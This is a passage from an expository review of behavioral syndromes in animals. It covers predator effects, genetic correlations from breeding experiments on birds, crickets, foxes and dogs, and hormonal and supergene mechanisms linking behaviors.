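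The tadpoles also show how predators could make a syndrome look stronger without changing it. Exposed tadpoles differed more from one another, and their repeatability was 0.45 for swimming and 0.26 for emergence, against 0.24 and 0.12 in the unexposed group. If there were no within-individual correlation, the formula for raw correlations would give about −0.13 for exposed tadpoles and −0.06 for unexposed ones. A researcher who tested each tadpole once could therefore find a link twice as strong among the exposed animals, although the underlying syndrome was the same. The difference in repeatability was uncertain, but the early stickleback comparisons relied largely on raw correlations and may include some of this effect.

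McPherson and colleagues attribute the lack of a difference to genes moving between pools. Male frogs carry tadpoles from the same clutch to several pools, so a syndrome that evolved because of predators would spread to tadpoles that had never met a predator. Sticklebacks in separate ponds could evolve differently because they rarely interbreed.

This explanation plausibly accounts for an inherited syndrome in the unexposed tadpoles, but not for why living with predators failed to strengthen the correlation further. In Bell and Sih's sticklebacks, living with predators strengthened it within one generation. McPherson and colleagues suggest that this happened only because those fish came from a population without a history of strong predation. A direct test would compare the tadpoles with ones from an isolated population that has long lived without predators.

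### Cloudy water and diet

Conditions other than predators could also alter a syndrome. Singh and Bhat (2026), in *Behavioral trait (co)variances and plasticity in response to turbidity in wild zebrafish*, kept wild-caught adult zebrafish for a month in either clear water or water clouded with clay. They then tested 42 fish from each group in both kinds of water and repeated the tests after a two-day gap. The tests measured how long a fish took to leave a sheltered chamber, how much of an open area it visited, and how often it attacked a mirror.

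Among fish kept in clear water, the more active ones emerged sooner, with an among-individual correlation of −0.38 between activity and emergence time. Singh and Bhat found no syndrome among fish kept in cloudy water. Within individuals in that group, however, aggression and emergence time had a correlation of 0.26, so a fish apparently attacked the mirror more on the occasions when it was slower to emerge. This is the reverse of a link between boldness and aggression, and it describes temporary changes in each fish.

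The month in cloudy water may have weakened the syndrome, but the evidence is thin. Singh and Bhat judged each correlation by whether its interval included zero, which does not test whether the two groups differed. Fish failed to emerge within the five-minute limit in 46% of trials, so many of the shyest received the same score. Singh and Bhat also warn that two trials in each kind of water may be too few to rank the fish reliably.

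Diet could influence a syndrome in two ways. Unequal feeding could link behaviors directly. Han and Dingemanse expect carbohydrates, for example, to fuel both activity and exploration. Diet might also alter how strongly a gene affects each behavior, so the genetic correlation would differ between a population with plenty of protein and one with little. Han and Dingemanse expect these effects to differ between males and females, which need different diets to reproduce well.

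These are predictions, and the experiments they collected measured how diet changes single behaviors. The results are mixed. Mormon crickets were less cannibalistic when they had protein-rich food, which fits the prediction that hungry animals are more aggressive, but female wolf spiders became more aggressive when their food was richer in protein and vitamins. To test the larger claim, researchers would have to raise related animals on controlled diets and measure at least two behaviors repeatedly in each animal.

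### What this means for the adaptive hypothesis

Together, the stickleback studies make it unlikely that the link between boldness and aggression is unbreakable, but they give much weaker support to the claim that predators cause the link to evolve. Bell and Sih's experiment showed that selective deaths can contribute to a correlation, but the experiments that added predators to ponds did not find the stronger correlations that the adaptive hypothesis predicts. Neither pond experiment measured both boldness toward a predator and aggression, so the original stickleback result has still not been tested directly over several generations.

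A convincing test would take many populations, some from waters with dangerous predators and some from safe waters, and raise their offspring under identical conditions. If the correlation still differed according to the predators their ancestors faced, the offspring's own experience could not explain the difference. The result might also depend on the species, since in field crickets the genetic correlations between behaviors are similar even in populations that live far apart.

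## Breeding experiments and inherited correlations

Whether selection on boldness also changes aggression depends on their genetic correlation, which is the correlation between the inherited parts of the two traits. Most of the stickleback comparisons use raw correlations, which also include the effects of food, upbringing and passing mood. Biologists isolate the inherited part by comparing relatives, or by breeding animals for one trait and measuring which others change.

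### How relatives reveal a genetic correlation

If some genes make an animal both bold and aggressive, a bold animal's relatives should be more aggressive than average, and close relatives more so than distant ones. But relatives often share more than genes. Young birds in one nest have the same parents, food and parasites, and any of these could make the whole brood both bold and aggressive.

Breeders use half-siblings to estimate how much two traits are correlated through inheritance. They mate one male with several females and raise the offspring separately. Offspring of different mothers then share about a quarter of their genes through the father, and little else. The covariance between one half-sibling's boldness and another's aggression is therefore about a quarter of the genetic covariance between the two traits. Multiplying it by four and dividing by the product of the traits' genetic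 standard deviations gives the genetic correlation. With a longer pedigree, a statistical model can use data from all known relatives at once.

In the wild, researchers can separate the effects of genes and upbringing by swapping young between nests. Brommer and Kluen (2012), in *Exploring the genetics of nestling personality traits in a wild passerine bird*, did this with blue tits in Finland over three breeding seasons. They swapped two-day-old nestlings between broods of the same age, and two weeks later they tested 2,896 birds. They held each bird on its back and counted its struggles, scoring birds that struggled little as docile. Next they timed 30 breaths. Finally, they scored handling aggression, which was how much the bird struggled and pecked while they measured its leg, head, wing and tail.

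Heritability, the share of a trait's variation that comes from inherited differences, was 29% for handling aggression, 17% for breathing rate and 16% for docility. The nest a bird grew up in accounted for another 10% to 16% of the variation. Aggression had a genetic correlation of −0.75 with docility and −0.50 with breathing rate. Brommer and Kluen suggest that some nestlings inherit a greater sensitivity to stress, so they breathe fast and freeze when a person holds them.

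The raw correlation between aggression and docility was −0.46, and genes account for only about a third of it. The formula for raw correlations, with heritability in place of repeatability, gives a genetic part of −0.75 × √(0.29 × 0.16) = −0.16. Most of the rest came from differences that neither genes nor nests explained. These may include passing moods, because the researchers tested each bird only once. Both scores also depended on struggling in the hand, so the study's strongest genetic correlation may be between two measures of a single trait. The genetic correlation between fast breathing and docility was 0.43 and not clearly different from zero, which fits the earlier finding that this link appeared within individual fledglings.

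### Predicting the response to selection

Once biologists have estimated the genetic variances and covariances, they can predict how a population will respond to selection:

Δz = Gβ

Here Δz is the change in the average of each trait from one generation to the next. G is a table, or matrix, with the genetic variance of each trait on its diagonal and the genetic covariances elsewhere. β is the strength of selection acting directly on each trait. For two traits, the equation becomes:

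Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Suppose boldness and aggression each have a genetic variance of 1 and their genetic correlation is 0.5, so the covariance G₁₂ is also 0.5. The table shows what happens under four kinds of selection.

| Selection on boldness | Selection on aggression | Change in boldness | Change in aggression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
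| 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

If predation favors bold animals and has no direct effect on aggression, aggression still rises half as much as boldness. The correlation makes the response 50% larger when selection favors both traits and 50% smaller when it favors bold but peaceful animals. In the last row, selection against aggression is just strong enough to keep it from changing, and boldness rises by 0.75.

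A correlation of 0.5 therefore slows some kinds of evolution without preventing any. The population can still become bold and peaceful, but it takes twice as long. Only a perfect correlation would rule this out, because the two effects would then cancel exactly. So even when two populations have evolved different combinations of traits, the correlation may still be a strong constraint in the short term.

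### How much the correlations constrain evolution

Autonomy measures how much of the inherited variation in one direction is independent of variation in other directions. In the example, boldness rises by 1 when aggression can change too and by 0.75 when selection holds aggression constant, so the autonomy of boldness is 0.75. Biologists average autonomy over all possible directions of selection, including those that favor combinations of traits. An average of 1 means that the traits can evolve independently, and 0 means that at least one combination cannot change. For two traits with equal genetic variances and a genetic correlation of r, the average is √(1 − r²), which is 0.87 in the example.

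Dochtermann and Dingemanse (2013), in *Behavioral syndromes as evolutionary constraints*, collected 35 genetic matrices from 15 studies of animals including sticklebacks, great tits, crickets, mice and dogs. The mean autonomy was 0.67, with a standard error of 0.08, which they interpret as a reduction of about a third in a population's capacity to respond to selection. Two equally variable traits would need a genetic correlation of about 0.74 to produce the same figure. This reduction is an average, and a population can respond faster than usual when selection favors the combination of traits its genes already produce.

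For comparison, Dochtermann and Dingemanse converted the average genetic correlations for two other kinds of trait into autonomies, and got 0.87 for body measurements and 0.82 for life-history traits, such as the timing of reproduction. Behavior may therefore be more constrained than either, but the margin of error around behavior's autonomy of 0.67 includes the life-history figure. The comparison is also rough because the two higher figures come from average correlations rather than complete matrices.

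Sampling error exaggerates constraint, since estimated correlations are rarely zero even when the true ones are. To correct for this, Dochtermann and Dingemanse simulated 1,000 sets of uncorrelated traits for each matrix and adjusted its estimated autonomy. The adjustment raised one stickleback population's autonomy from 0.455 to 0.485. The correction may be too small, because a genetic correlation estimated from relatives is much less precise than an ordinary correlation across the same number of animals.

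Autonomy does not show why traits are linked, and the cause affects how long the constraint lasts. Linkage disequilibrium tends to fade once selection stops favoring the combination, while pleiotropy can persist until mutations alter how the genes work. Dochtermann and Dingemanse propose a direct test, which is to take a species whose bold animals are also aggressive and selectively breed those that are aggressive but shy. If linkage disequilibrium is the main cause, the population should soon produce many such animals.

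### Great tits bred for exploration

A simpler breeding experiment selects for one trait and measures another. In the Netherlands, researchers hand-raised wild great tit nestlings and gave them the two kinds of test that *Epigenetics of Animal Personality* describes. They let each bird into an unfamiliar room with five artificial trees and timed how long it took to visit four of them. They also put a penlight battery and a Pink Panther figure in its home cage and recorded how closely it approached. They then bred fast explorers with each other and slow explorers with each other. *Realized heritability of personalities in the great tit* estimated a heritability of 54% from the response to four generations of selection.

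A second pair of lines came from selection for risk-taking. The researchers let a bird take one mealworm from a table, and as it came for another they made a steel plate spring up in front of it. A bird that soon returned for the worm counted as a risk-taker. Van Oers, de Jong and colleagues (2004), in *Genetic correlations of avian personality traits*, combined the two experiments to estimate the genetic correlation:

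r_G = √((CR₁/R₁) × (CR₂/R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the responses of exploration and risk-taking when breeders select for them directly. CR₁ and CR₂ are their responses when breeders select only for the other trait. In the boldness and aggression example, each ratio is 0.5, and the formula gives the correlation of 0.5.

Birds from the fast-exploring line returned to the table sooner after the scare than birds from the slow line (p = 0.02). Birds bred for risk-taking explored the unfamiliar room faster than birds bred for caution (p = 0.04). The risk-taking birds also tended to approach new objects more readily, but with seven nests in each line this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42).

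In the manuscript of this paper in van Oers's thesis, the genetic correlation between risk-taking and exploring the room was 0.51 when calculated from individual birds and 1.00 when calculated from nest averages. For risk-taking and approaching objects, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.94. Both methods use the same birds, so the gap between 0.51 and 1.00 shows how imprecise the estimates are. Birds in a line also share ancestors, and in a small line, chance can change the frequency of genes that were not under selection. Such chance changes are less likely to explain the whole result, because selection on either trait changed the other in the expected direction.

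Van Oers and colleagues consider pleiotropy a more likely cause than linkage disequilibrium, though they acknowledge that their experiment cannot rule out the latter. Correlational selection must be strong and persistent to maintain a high genetic correlation, but in wild great tits, selection on exploration differed between the sexes and from year to year. The correlation may apply only to young birds, since the tests took place within about 100 days of hatching. *Exploratory behavior undergoes genotype–age interactions in a wild bird* reports that the heritability of exploration falls during a great tit's first year and that partly different genes affect it at different ages.

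Breeding experiments on mammals show similar side effects. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production Efficiency, Coping Behavior, and Domestication* describes mice that used more nest material after being bred for quick attacks. Mice in another experiment became more aggressive when bred for nest building. Rats bred for low fear in a brightly lit runway were more aggressive than rats bred for timidity. This result is closer to the classic link between boldness and aggression.

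### Four populations of field crickets

A genetic correlation in one population cannot show whether the same mechanism links the traits in other populations. Royauté, Hedrick and Dochtermann (2020), in *Behavioural syndromes shape evolutionary trajectories via conserved genetic architecture*, therefore compared four populations of the field cricket *Gryllus integer*. They collected about 50 females from each population, one in California, one in Arizona and two in New Mexico. The sites differed in climate, predators and parasites, and some were more than 1,500 km apart.

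The females had already mated in the wild, so the fathers of their offspring were unknown. The team raised these offspring in the laboratory and mated them at random within each population, pairing some males with several females to produce half-siblings. They repeated this for another generation. In all, they tested about 950 adult crickets from three generations.

One test measured how long a cricket took to leave an artificial burrow. In another, the cricket explored a bare arena. The third test used an arena floored with paper soaked in diluted gecko droppings, which make crickets move more. The team took seven measures of behavior from the three tests, including the distance covered in each arena.

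Under the constraint hypothesis, the inherited part of the syndrome should have the same structure everywhere. For each population, Royauté and colleagues found the combination of behaviors with the most genetic variation, then compared these combinations between populations on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Two of the six pairs of populations were clearly similar, at 0.89 and 0.77. The team found no good evidence that the broader pattern of genetic variation differed between populations. Average behavior did differ, but mainly along one of the combinations the populations shared. Mean autonomy ranged from 0.47 to 0.61, lower than the average Dochtermann and Dingemanse found across species.

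Correlational selection could produce the same structure in all four populations if it favored the same combinations everywhere. Royauté and colleagues think this is unlikely because the sites have such different climates and enemies. They also argue that similar selection should make neighboring populations the most alike. The two in New Mexico lived closest together, but the similarity between their main directions was only 0.38. However, such a low similarity is also evidence against a structure common to all four populations.

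The breeding results also favor pleiotropy or genes that lie close together on a chromosome. If the behaviors depend on separate, unlinked genes, random mating should break up the combinations and roughly halve the genetic correlations in each generation. Their average strength was 0.36 in the second laboratory generation and 0.38 in the third, when halving would have reduced it to 0.18.

The evidence for a shared structure is weaker than it first appears. The team treated a similarity above 0.71 as significant because two random directions in seven dimensions are that similar only 5% of the time. But the seven measures were on different scales, and nearly all of the genetic variation was in three of them: the time to leave the burrow and the two distances. In three dimensions, two random directions are that similar 29% of the time, so chance could easily produce two similar pairs out of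 six. Each population's main direction also had a similarity of 0.79 to 0.90 with the nearest of three shared axes, but a random direction in three dimensions averages 0.83 with the nearest of three perpendicular axes.

The steady correlations are therefore the better evidence, but the team averaged them without regard to sign, so random errors would keep the average above zero even if every true correlation had disappeared. These errors were probably large in the last generation, which had only 163 crickets. The raw correlations are more precise and also held steady, averaging 0.32 in the first generation and 0.33 in the last, whereas the adaptive hypothesis predicted a fall to 0.26. Royauté and colleagues had no replicate lines and do not regard this result as conclusive on its own. They also note that pleiotropy and linkage disequilibrium can both contribute to the same correlation. The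 cricket results moderately support a lasting genetic link, but do not establish that all four populations have the same one.

### Different syndromes in males and females

The 2020 analysis estimated one set of genetic correlations for both sexes. Royauté, Hedrick and Dochtermann later estimated them separately for the male and female crickets in *Sex-specific behavioral syndromes allow the independent evolution of behavioral dimorphism* (2021). Males with genes for high activity in the bare arena tended to leave the burrow slowly, with a genetic correlation of 0.47 between activity and emergence time. In females the correlation was −0.45, so those with genes for high activity tended to leave quickly. Active fathers tended to have sons that were slow to emerge and daughters that were fast.

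The cross-sex genetic correlation shows whether the same genes affect a trait in males and females. For emergence time it was −0.09, so a father's inherited tendency to emerge quickly would do little to predict how quickly his daughters emerge. The distances in the two arenas had cross-sex correlations of about 0.65, and the link between the two distances was equally strong in both sexes. Royauté and colleagues suggest that emergence serves different purposes in males and females. Females have to travel to find mates, while males stay near a burrow and sing, which attracts predators and parasites as well as females.

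The female estimates are uncertain, partly because average heritability was only 0.10 in females, against 0.47 in males. The interval for the female correlation ran from −0.92 to 0.11. If the reversal is real, the same genome can link activity and boldness in opposite ways, depending on the animal's sex. That would be hard to reconcile with a mechanism that always makes active animals bold. It would also mean that the 2020 analysis had averaged two opposite patterns. In another cricket, *Teleogryllus emma*, activity and aggression are linked only in males, according to *Activity‐aggression behavioural syndromes exist in males but not in females*.

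### Foxes bred for tameness

The best-known breeding experiment on behavior is also the most disputed. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began it in 1959 at an institute in Novosibirsk, Siberia, and Lyudmila Trut soon became the experiment's lead researcher (Dugatkin, 2018). Belyaev wanted to explain why domesticated mammals seem to share traits with no obvious connection to living among people, such as white patches and floppy ears. Biologists call this collection of traits the domestication syndrome, which, unlike a behavioral syndrome, includes physical traits.

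Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from Soviet fur farms. A researcher put a hand into each fox's cage, and the foxes that reacted with the least fear became the parents of the next generation. Within about ten generations, some foxes were seeking human attention. The researchers also reported floppy ears, curled tails, white patches and longer breeding seasons, and later shorter and wider faces. They had selected only for behavior, so these changes looked like correlated responses to that selection.

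Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch (2014), in *The "domestication syndrome" in mammals*, proposed that changes in neural crest cells could explain both tameness and the physical traits that accompany it. These cells form early in an embryo and migrate through it, giving rise to pigment cells, parts of the skull, teeth and ears, and the part of the adrenal glands that releases adrenaline. If the tamest animals have slightly fewer of these cells, or cells that migrate less well, they should have a weaker fear response. They might also have smaller jaws, softer ears, and white fur where pigment cells failed to arrive. The hypothesis attributes this link to pleiotropy in many genes, each with a small effect on the neural crest.

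Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, object that the experiment started with farm foxes from Canada rather than wild ones. Farmers on Prince Edward Island had been breeding foxes since the 1880s. They selected for unusual coats, including white markings, and some of their foxes were already friendly. A photograph from 1922 shows the fur promoter Leo Frank holding one. Frank supplied 65 pairs to the Soviet Union in 1928. White patches, floppy ears and longer breeding seasons all appeared in Canada before Belyaev began selecting foxes.

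Lord and colleagues also collected the published frequencies of the reported side effects:

| Trait | Foxes selected for tameness | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The floppy ears described in popular accounts were very rare, and hardly more common in the tame foxes than in other foxes. White patches and curled tails did become more common, but this could be due to chance, since the foxes descended from few founders. Lower fear may also have caused some changes directly. For example, chronic stress suppresses breeding in captivity, so a calmer fox might breed for longer without any special genetic link between tameness and breeding.

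White patches of Canadian origin could still have become more common as a correlated response to selection for tameness, because the response equation applies to genetic variation that a population already has. If the same genes affect fear and coat color, tamer foxes within the tame population should have white patches more often. Lord and colleagues found no published data on this, which is a more serious gap. In rats bred for tameness, genetic mapping showed that white patches and low fear were not associated.

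Wright and colleagues defend the domestication syndrome in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*. They accept some of the points about the foxes' origins but argue that the criteria are too strict and exclude traits that are nearly universal in domesticated animals. Lord, Larson and Karlsson maintain in their reply, *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, that there is too little data to show that the syndrome exists. A looser definition might capture features common to many domesticated animals, but evidence that selection for tameness caused them would still be missing.

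### Tame junglefowl and modern dogs

A breeding experiment on red junglefowl, the main ancestor of chickens, tested more directly whether selecting for tameness changes other behavior. *Effects of Divergent Selection for Fear of Humans on Behaviour* reports that selection produced a clear difference in fear of people but had relatively small effects on exploration, foraging and social behavior. The less fearful birds also grew larger and had higher metabolic rates. Selection for tameness can therefore have physical side effects without greatly changing an animal's other behavior.

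Small effects do not prove that the behaviors are genetically independent. In *Heritability and Genetic Correlations of Fear-Related Behaviour in Red Junglefowl*, the heritability of fear of humans was only 0.17, so even a strong genetic correlation would have changed other traits only slowly. The genetic correlation between fear and movement in an open arena at four weeks of age was −0.18, with a standard error of 0.33, which is compatible with either a fairly strong link or none.

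Hansen Wheat and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural correlations of the domestication syndrome are decoupled in modern dog breeds*, compared sociability, playfulness, fearfulness and aggression in more than 76,000 dogs from 78 breeds. Across all the dogs, sociability correlated with playfulness, and fearfulness with aggression, as expected under the domestication syndrome. But these correlations were weaker in modern breeds than in ancient ones. Hansen Wheat and colleagues conclude that recent selection has partly separated behaviors that changed together earlier in domestication.

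Breeders created most modern dog breeds within the last two centuries. That is enough time to break up combinations of separate genes but little time to undo pleiotropy, so the dog results fit linkage disequilibrium somewhat better. However, these results rest on raw correlations, and breeds also differ in their founders and in how people raise them.

Aggression is linked to fear in dogs but to boldness in Huntingford's sticklebacks. A frightened dog may growl to keep a stranger away, while a stickleback attacks a rival to hold a territory. Breeding against fear could therefore reduce defensive aggression in one species but leave territorial aggression unchanged, or even increase it, in another.

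## Hormones, single genes and linked blocks of genes

A breeding experiment can show that two behaviors share an inherited cause, but not what connects them inside the body. Hormones are an obvious candidate because the blood carries each one to many tissues. They are also easier to manipulate than genes, since a researcher can raise an animal's hormone level with a small implant.

### How one hormone can link behaviors

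In *Hormones and Life Histories*, Ketterson and Nolan (1992) use testosterone in male birds to explain how hormones act. Longer days, a rival's challenge or a female's behavior can cause the brain to signal the pituitary gland, which releases hormones that make the testes secrete testosterone. The blood carries testosterone to the brain, muscles, skin and other glands. A cell responds only if it has receptors, proteins that bind the hormone, and some cells must first use an enzyme to convert testosterone into another hormone. Testosterone makes a male more likely to sing and fight, for example, and less likely to feed his young, but it does not trigger behavior directly.

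A gene that raises testosterone can therefore change all these behaviors, which is a form of pleiotropy. Suppose two behaviors, B₁ and B₂, both depend on the hormone level H:

B₁ = s₁H + e₁

B₂ = s₂H + e₂

Here s₁ and s₂ measure how sensitive each behavior is to the hormone, and e₁ and e₂ stand for everything else that affects it. If the hormone is the only thing connecting the behaviors, their covariance is:

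cov(B₁, B₂) = s₁s₂ × var(H)

If s₂ falls to zero, the covariance disappears, however much the hormone varies between animals. A tissue can lose the link in this way if it evolves fewer receptors, receptors that bind the hormone less strongly, or less of the converting enzyme. In quail, testosterone activates both copulation and crowing. Copulation depends on an enzyme that turns testosterone into estradiol, a form of estrogen, in one part of the brain, while crowing depends on a different enzyme in another part. A mutation that reduced one enzyme could therefore change one behavior without affecting the other.

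The link can still hold in the short term. When breeders selected quail for frequent mating, the birds' aggressiveness and the size of a testosterone-dependent gland also changed. Tissues also sometimes respond to a hormone where biologists expect them not to. *Life History Trade-Offs and Behavioral Sensitivity to Testosterone* reports that testosterone implants made female tree swallows more aggressive but also reduced the time they spent incubating eggs. The two standard hypotheses, developed for males, predicted no effect on parental care.

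### Testosterone implants in juncos

Ketterson and Nolan tested the effects of testosterone on wild dark-eyed juncos, small songbirds that nest on the ground in the mountains of Virginia. They implanted two 10-millimeter tubes in each male, either filled with testosterone or left empty. A male junco's testosterone normally peaks in early spring and falls before he has young to feed. The testosterone implants kept it near that peak for much of the breeding season, as in species whose males mate with several females.

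Males treated with testosterone sang more and brought less food to their nestlings. Preliminary radio tracking suggested that they ranged more widely. They also had more of the stress hormone corticosterone, and those treated in early spring lost their winter fat sooner. In October, only six of ten males that still had testosterone implants had begun to replace their main wing feathers, while all nine controls had finished or nearly finished.

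These changes had surprisingly little effect on how well the birds bred:

| Outcome | Testosterone | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Older males that gained a territory | 71% | 65% |
| First-year males that gained a territory | 46% | 38% |
| Nests from which at least one young bird fledged | 33% | 33% |
| Average number of young fledged per brood | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Female partners that returned the next year | 42% | 46% |

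None of the differences was significant, though the samples were too small to rule out modest effects. The females brought more food to make up for their partners bringing less. Predators also destroyed so many nests that a male's behavior may have mattered less than chance.

Counting the young in a male's own nest misses those he fathers elsewhere. Reed, Clark and colleagues (2006), in *Physiological Effects on Demography*, later combined survival and paternity over nine breeding seasons. Males treated with testosterone died sooner but fathered more young with other males' partners, and their overall fitness was higher than that of controls. To explain why male juncos have not evolved higher testosterone, Reed and colleagues suggest that its harmful effects on mates and offspring could stop the trait from spreading. If so, the link between behaviors is a constraint, because a male cannot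 gain the extra matings without also becoming a worse father.

The implants show that testosterone can change singing and parental care together, but not that natural differences in testosterone make some males sing more and provide less care. *Parental care, loss of paternity and circulating levels of testosterone and corticosterone* reports that natural testosterone levels in male black redstarts did not predict how much they fed their young. It also lists four other songbirds, including the junco, in which testosterone measured after capture was unrelated to parental care. However, juncos whose testosterone rose more after a hormone injection did differ in parental care, and red-winged blackbirds with more testosterone both sang more and had more aggressive encounters. Natural differences may therefore link some behaviors in some species, but probably less strongly than the implants suggest.

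### Stress hormones and coping styles

A broader theory concerns glucocorticoids, the stress hormones that include corticosterone in birds and cortisol in fish. In a 1999 review, Jaap Koolhaas and colleagues distinguished two coping styles. Proactive animals attack rivals readily, try to escape or remove a threat, and quickly form routines. Reactive animals are less aggressive, tend to freeze, and adjust more easily when their surroundings change. The theory also holds that proactive animals have a weaker glucocorticoid response to stress than reactive animals, which could explain why boldness and aggression go together.

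Breeding experiments on rainbow trout gave the theory some of its best support. British researchers confined trout, measured their cortisol, and bred one line from fish with a strong cortisol response and another from fish with a weak one. Fish from the low-cortisol line usually won fights against fish of the same size from the other line, and they started feeding sooner in a new tank. Selecting for a hormone response had changed both aggression and something like boldness.

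But Ruiz-Gomez and colleagues reported in 2008 that the two lines swapped behavior after a journey from Britain to Norway. The high-cortisol fish now fed sooner and won the fights, although their cortisol response was still stronger. They had lost more weight on the way, so hunger may have made them take more risks. A trout's cortisol response therefore does not fix its behavior, even in lines bred for that response.

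The pattern also does not hold consistently across species. *Coping styles vary with species' sociality and life history* (2023), a systematic review and meta-analysis, compared personality traits with glucocorticoid levels at rest and after stress. Most traits did not vary consistently with either level, but more aggressive or more sociable animals tended to have lower resting levels.

These exceptions give the theory only limited support. Its central prediction is about the response to stress, but the consistent results are about resting hormone levels. If low resting glucocorticoids make animals both more aggressive and more sociable, that should link those two traits, but it would not explain the link between aggression and boldness. Cause could also run the other way, because losing fights may raise an animal's stress hormones.

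The relationship between stress-induced glucocorticoids and behavior, especially anxiety and aggression, also depended on a species' life history. Resting glucocorticoid levels correlated more positively with anxiety in solitary species than in social ones. The review concludes that coping styles can evolve readily. If one mechanism tied glucocorticoids to the same behaviors in every vertebrate, the results would have been more uniform.

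### Metabolic rate

Energy use could link behaviors in a similar way. An animal that burns more energy at rest must find more food, which may require it to take risks and compete with others. In *The covariance between metabolic rate and behaviour varies across behaviours*, Mathot, Dingemanse and Nakagawa collected 163 estimates of the relationship between metabolic rate and behavior from 48 species. They excluded behavior recorded during the metabolic measurements because a restless animal would automatically score high on both.

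The average correlation between metabolic rate and behavior was about 0.26. Boldness, dominance, foraging and responses to stress increased with metabolic rate, while activity, exploration and sociability showed little or no relationship with it. Mathot and colleagues had predicted this difference. Defending food brings in energy, but exploring may use more energy than the animal gains from the food it finds.

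Mathot and colleagues also asked where animals get the energy for a high metabolic rate. If every animal had the same energy budget, one that used more at rest would have less left for behavior that uses a lot of energy. If a high metabolic rate instead helps an animal take in more energy, the animal should do more of everything that gains or uses energy. They favor the second explanation, but among the behaviors that use a lot of energy, metabolic rate was not significantly correlated with courtship or with physical performance, such as sprint speed. The evidence therefore rests heavily on responses to stress.

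The estimates also varied greatly, and sampling error accounted for only 7% of that variation. The type of behavior explained about 19% of the rest. The average was 0.30 in cold-blooded animals and 0.15 in warm-blooded ones, though this difference could be due to chance. Boldness could also affect metabolic rate, because bold animals may eat more, which may raise it.

### Blocks of genes that pass on together

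Hormones and metabolism vary continuously, but some species have distinct types that differ in many behaviors at once. The cause is often an inversion, a stretch of chromosome that has broken off and been reinserted backwards. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes normally swap segments, which separates gene variants. An inverted stretch cannot easily swap segments with a normal one, so offspring inherit all its variants as a block. Biologists call such a block a supergene if it controls a complex set of traits.

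This linkage disequilibrium does not fade under random mating, so researchers running a breeding experiment could mistake many genes for one pleiotropic gene. A small block like this might even explain why genetic correlations held steady in the laboratory crickets.

The table shows which behaviors go together in three well-studied species.

| Animal | Type | Behaviors that go together |
|---|---|---|
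| Ruff | Independent male, without the inversion | Fights for a small display court and courts females |
| Ruff | Satellite male, with one form of the inversion | Does not fight, and courts females beside an independent |
| Ruff | Faeder male, with another form | Neither fights nor courts, looks like a female, and sneaks matings |
| White-throated sparrow | White-striped, with the inversion | Sings more at intruders, and males seek more matings outside the pair and feed nestlings less |
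| White-throated sparrow | Tan-striped, without the inversion | Sings less at intruders, and males guard their mates and feed nestlings more |
| House mouse | Female with the t haplotype | Less active and slower to form a routine, but no less bold or exploratory |

### Three kinds of male ruff

Ruffs are wading birds whose males gather to display to females. Most males are independents. *Distinct space-use patterns are associated with alternative reproductive tactics in lekking ruffs* reports that 10–20% of males in wild populations are satellites and 1–2% are faeders. A male's type is fixed for life. Loveland, Giraldo-Deck and Kelly (2022), in *How inversion variants can shape neural circuitry*, describe the inversion (a reversed stretch of chromosome) that determines a male's type, which contains about 125 genes. Embryos with two copies die, so every satellite and faeder carries one inverted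 chromosome and one normal one.

Independents have high testosterone in their blood, while satellites and faeders have little testosterone but plenty of androstenedione, a weaker hormone. In *A single gene orchestrates androgen variation underlying male mating morphs in ruffs*, Loveland, Zemella and colleagues traced this difference largely to *HSD17B2*, a gene in the inversion whose enzyme turns testosterone into androstenedione. Satellites and faeders make more of the enzyme in their blood and in several brain areas, and their versions work faster. In laboratory tests, the faeder version was more than three times as efficient as the independent one, and changing a single amino acid in the independent version doubled its efficiency.

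The testes of satellites and faeders contained seven to eight times as much testosterone as those of independents, although the team had expected levels there to be low too. *HSD17B2* had low activity in the testes of all three types, which probably protects the testosterone that males need to make sperm. This protection is especially important for faeders, which have disproportionately large testes, according to *A dominant allele controls development into female mimic male and diminutive female*. One gene can therefore lower testosterone in the blood, and perhaps suppress fighting, without lowering testosterone in the testes.

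Satellites and faeders both have little testosterone in their blood, but only satellites court females, so low testosterone cannot be the whole explanation. The 2022 review suggests that satellites' courtship may depend on estradiol made in the brain. In ring doves, testosterone activates the more aggressive parts of courtship, while estradiol activates the display that invites a female to a nest site.

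In another experiment, adult female ruffs given testosterone grew male plumage and behaved like males of their own genetic type. This suggests the inversion affects how the brain develops or responds to hormones, as well as how much testosterone the body makes. But females with the inversion may have broken down the added testosterone faster, so the experiment does not separate these explanations.

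### A receptor gene in white-throated sparrows

White-throated sparrows provide more direct evidence about a single gene. Their inversions hold more than 1,000 genes, and almost every breeding pair has one white-striped and one tan-striped bird. White-striped birds have more testosterone and estradiol in the breeding season. However, Maney, Merritt and colleagues report in *Inside the supergene of the bird with four sexes* that white-striped birds remained more aggressive when experimenters gave both types the same hormone levels, so the two types must also differ in how their tissues respond to the hormones.

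One gene in the block, *ESR1*, makes a receptor for estrogen. White-striped birds have more *ESR1* activity in a brain area called the nucleus taeniae, and birds with more activity there sing more at intruders. Tan-striped birds have more in part of the preoptic area, and birds with more activity there feed nestlings more often. These differences already appear in nestlings, so adult behavior cannot have caused them.

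In a 2020 experiment, Merritt and colleagues used short strands of synthetic genetic material to reduce *ESR1* activity in the nucleus taeniae of captive sparrows. They then gave the birds estradiol and counted their attacks on another sparrow. Among control birds, estradiol increased aggression in the white-striped type but not the tan-striped type. White-striped birds with reduced *ESR1* activity responded like tan-striped ones. This was the first experiment to show that a specific gene in a supergene contributes to a behavioral difference between types.

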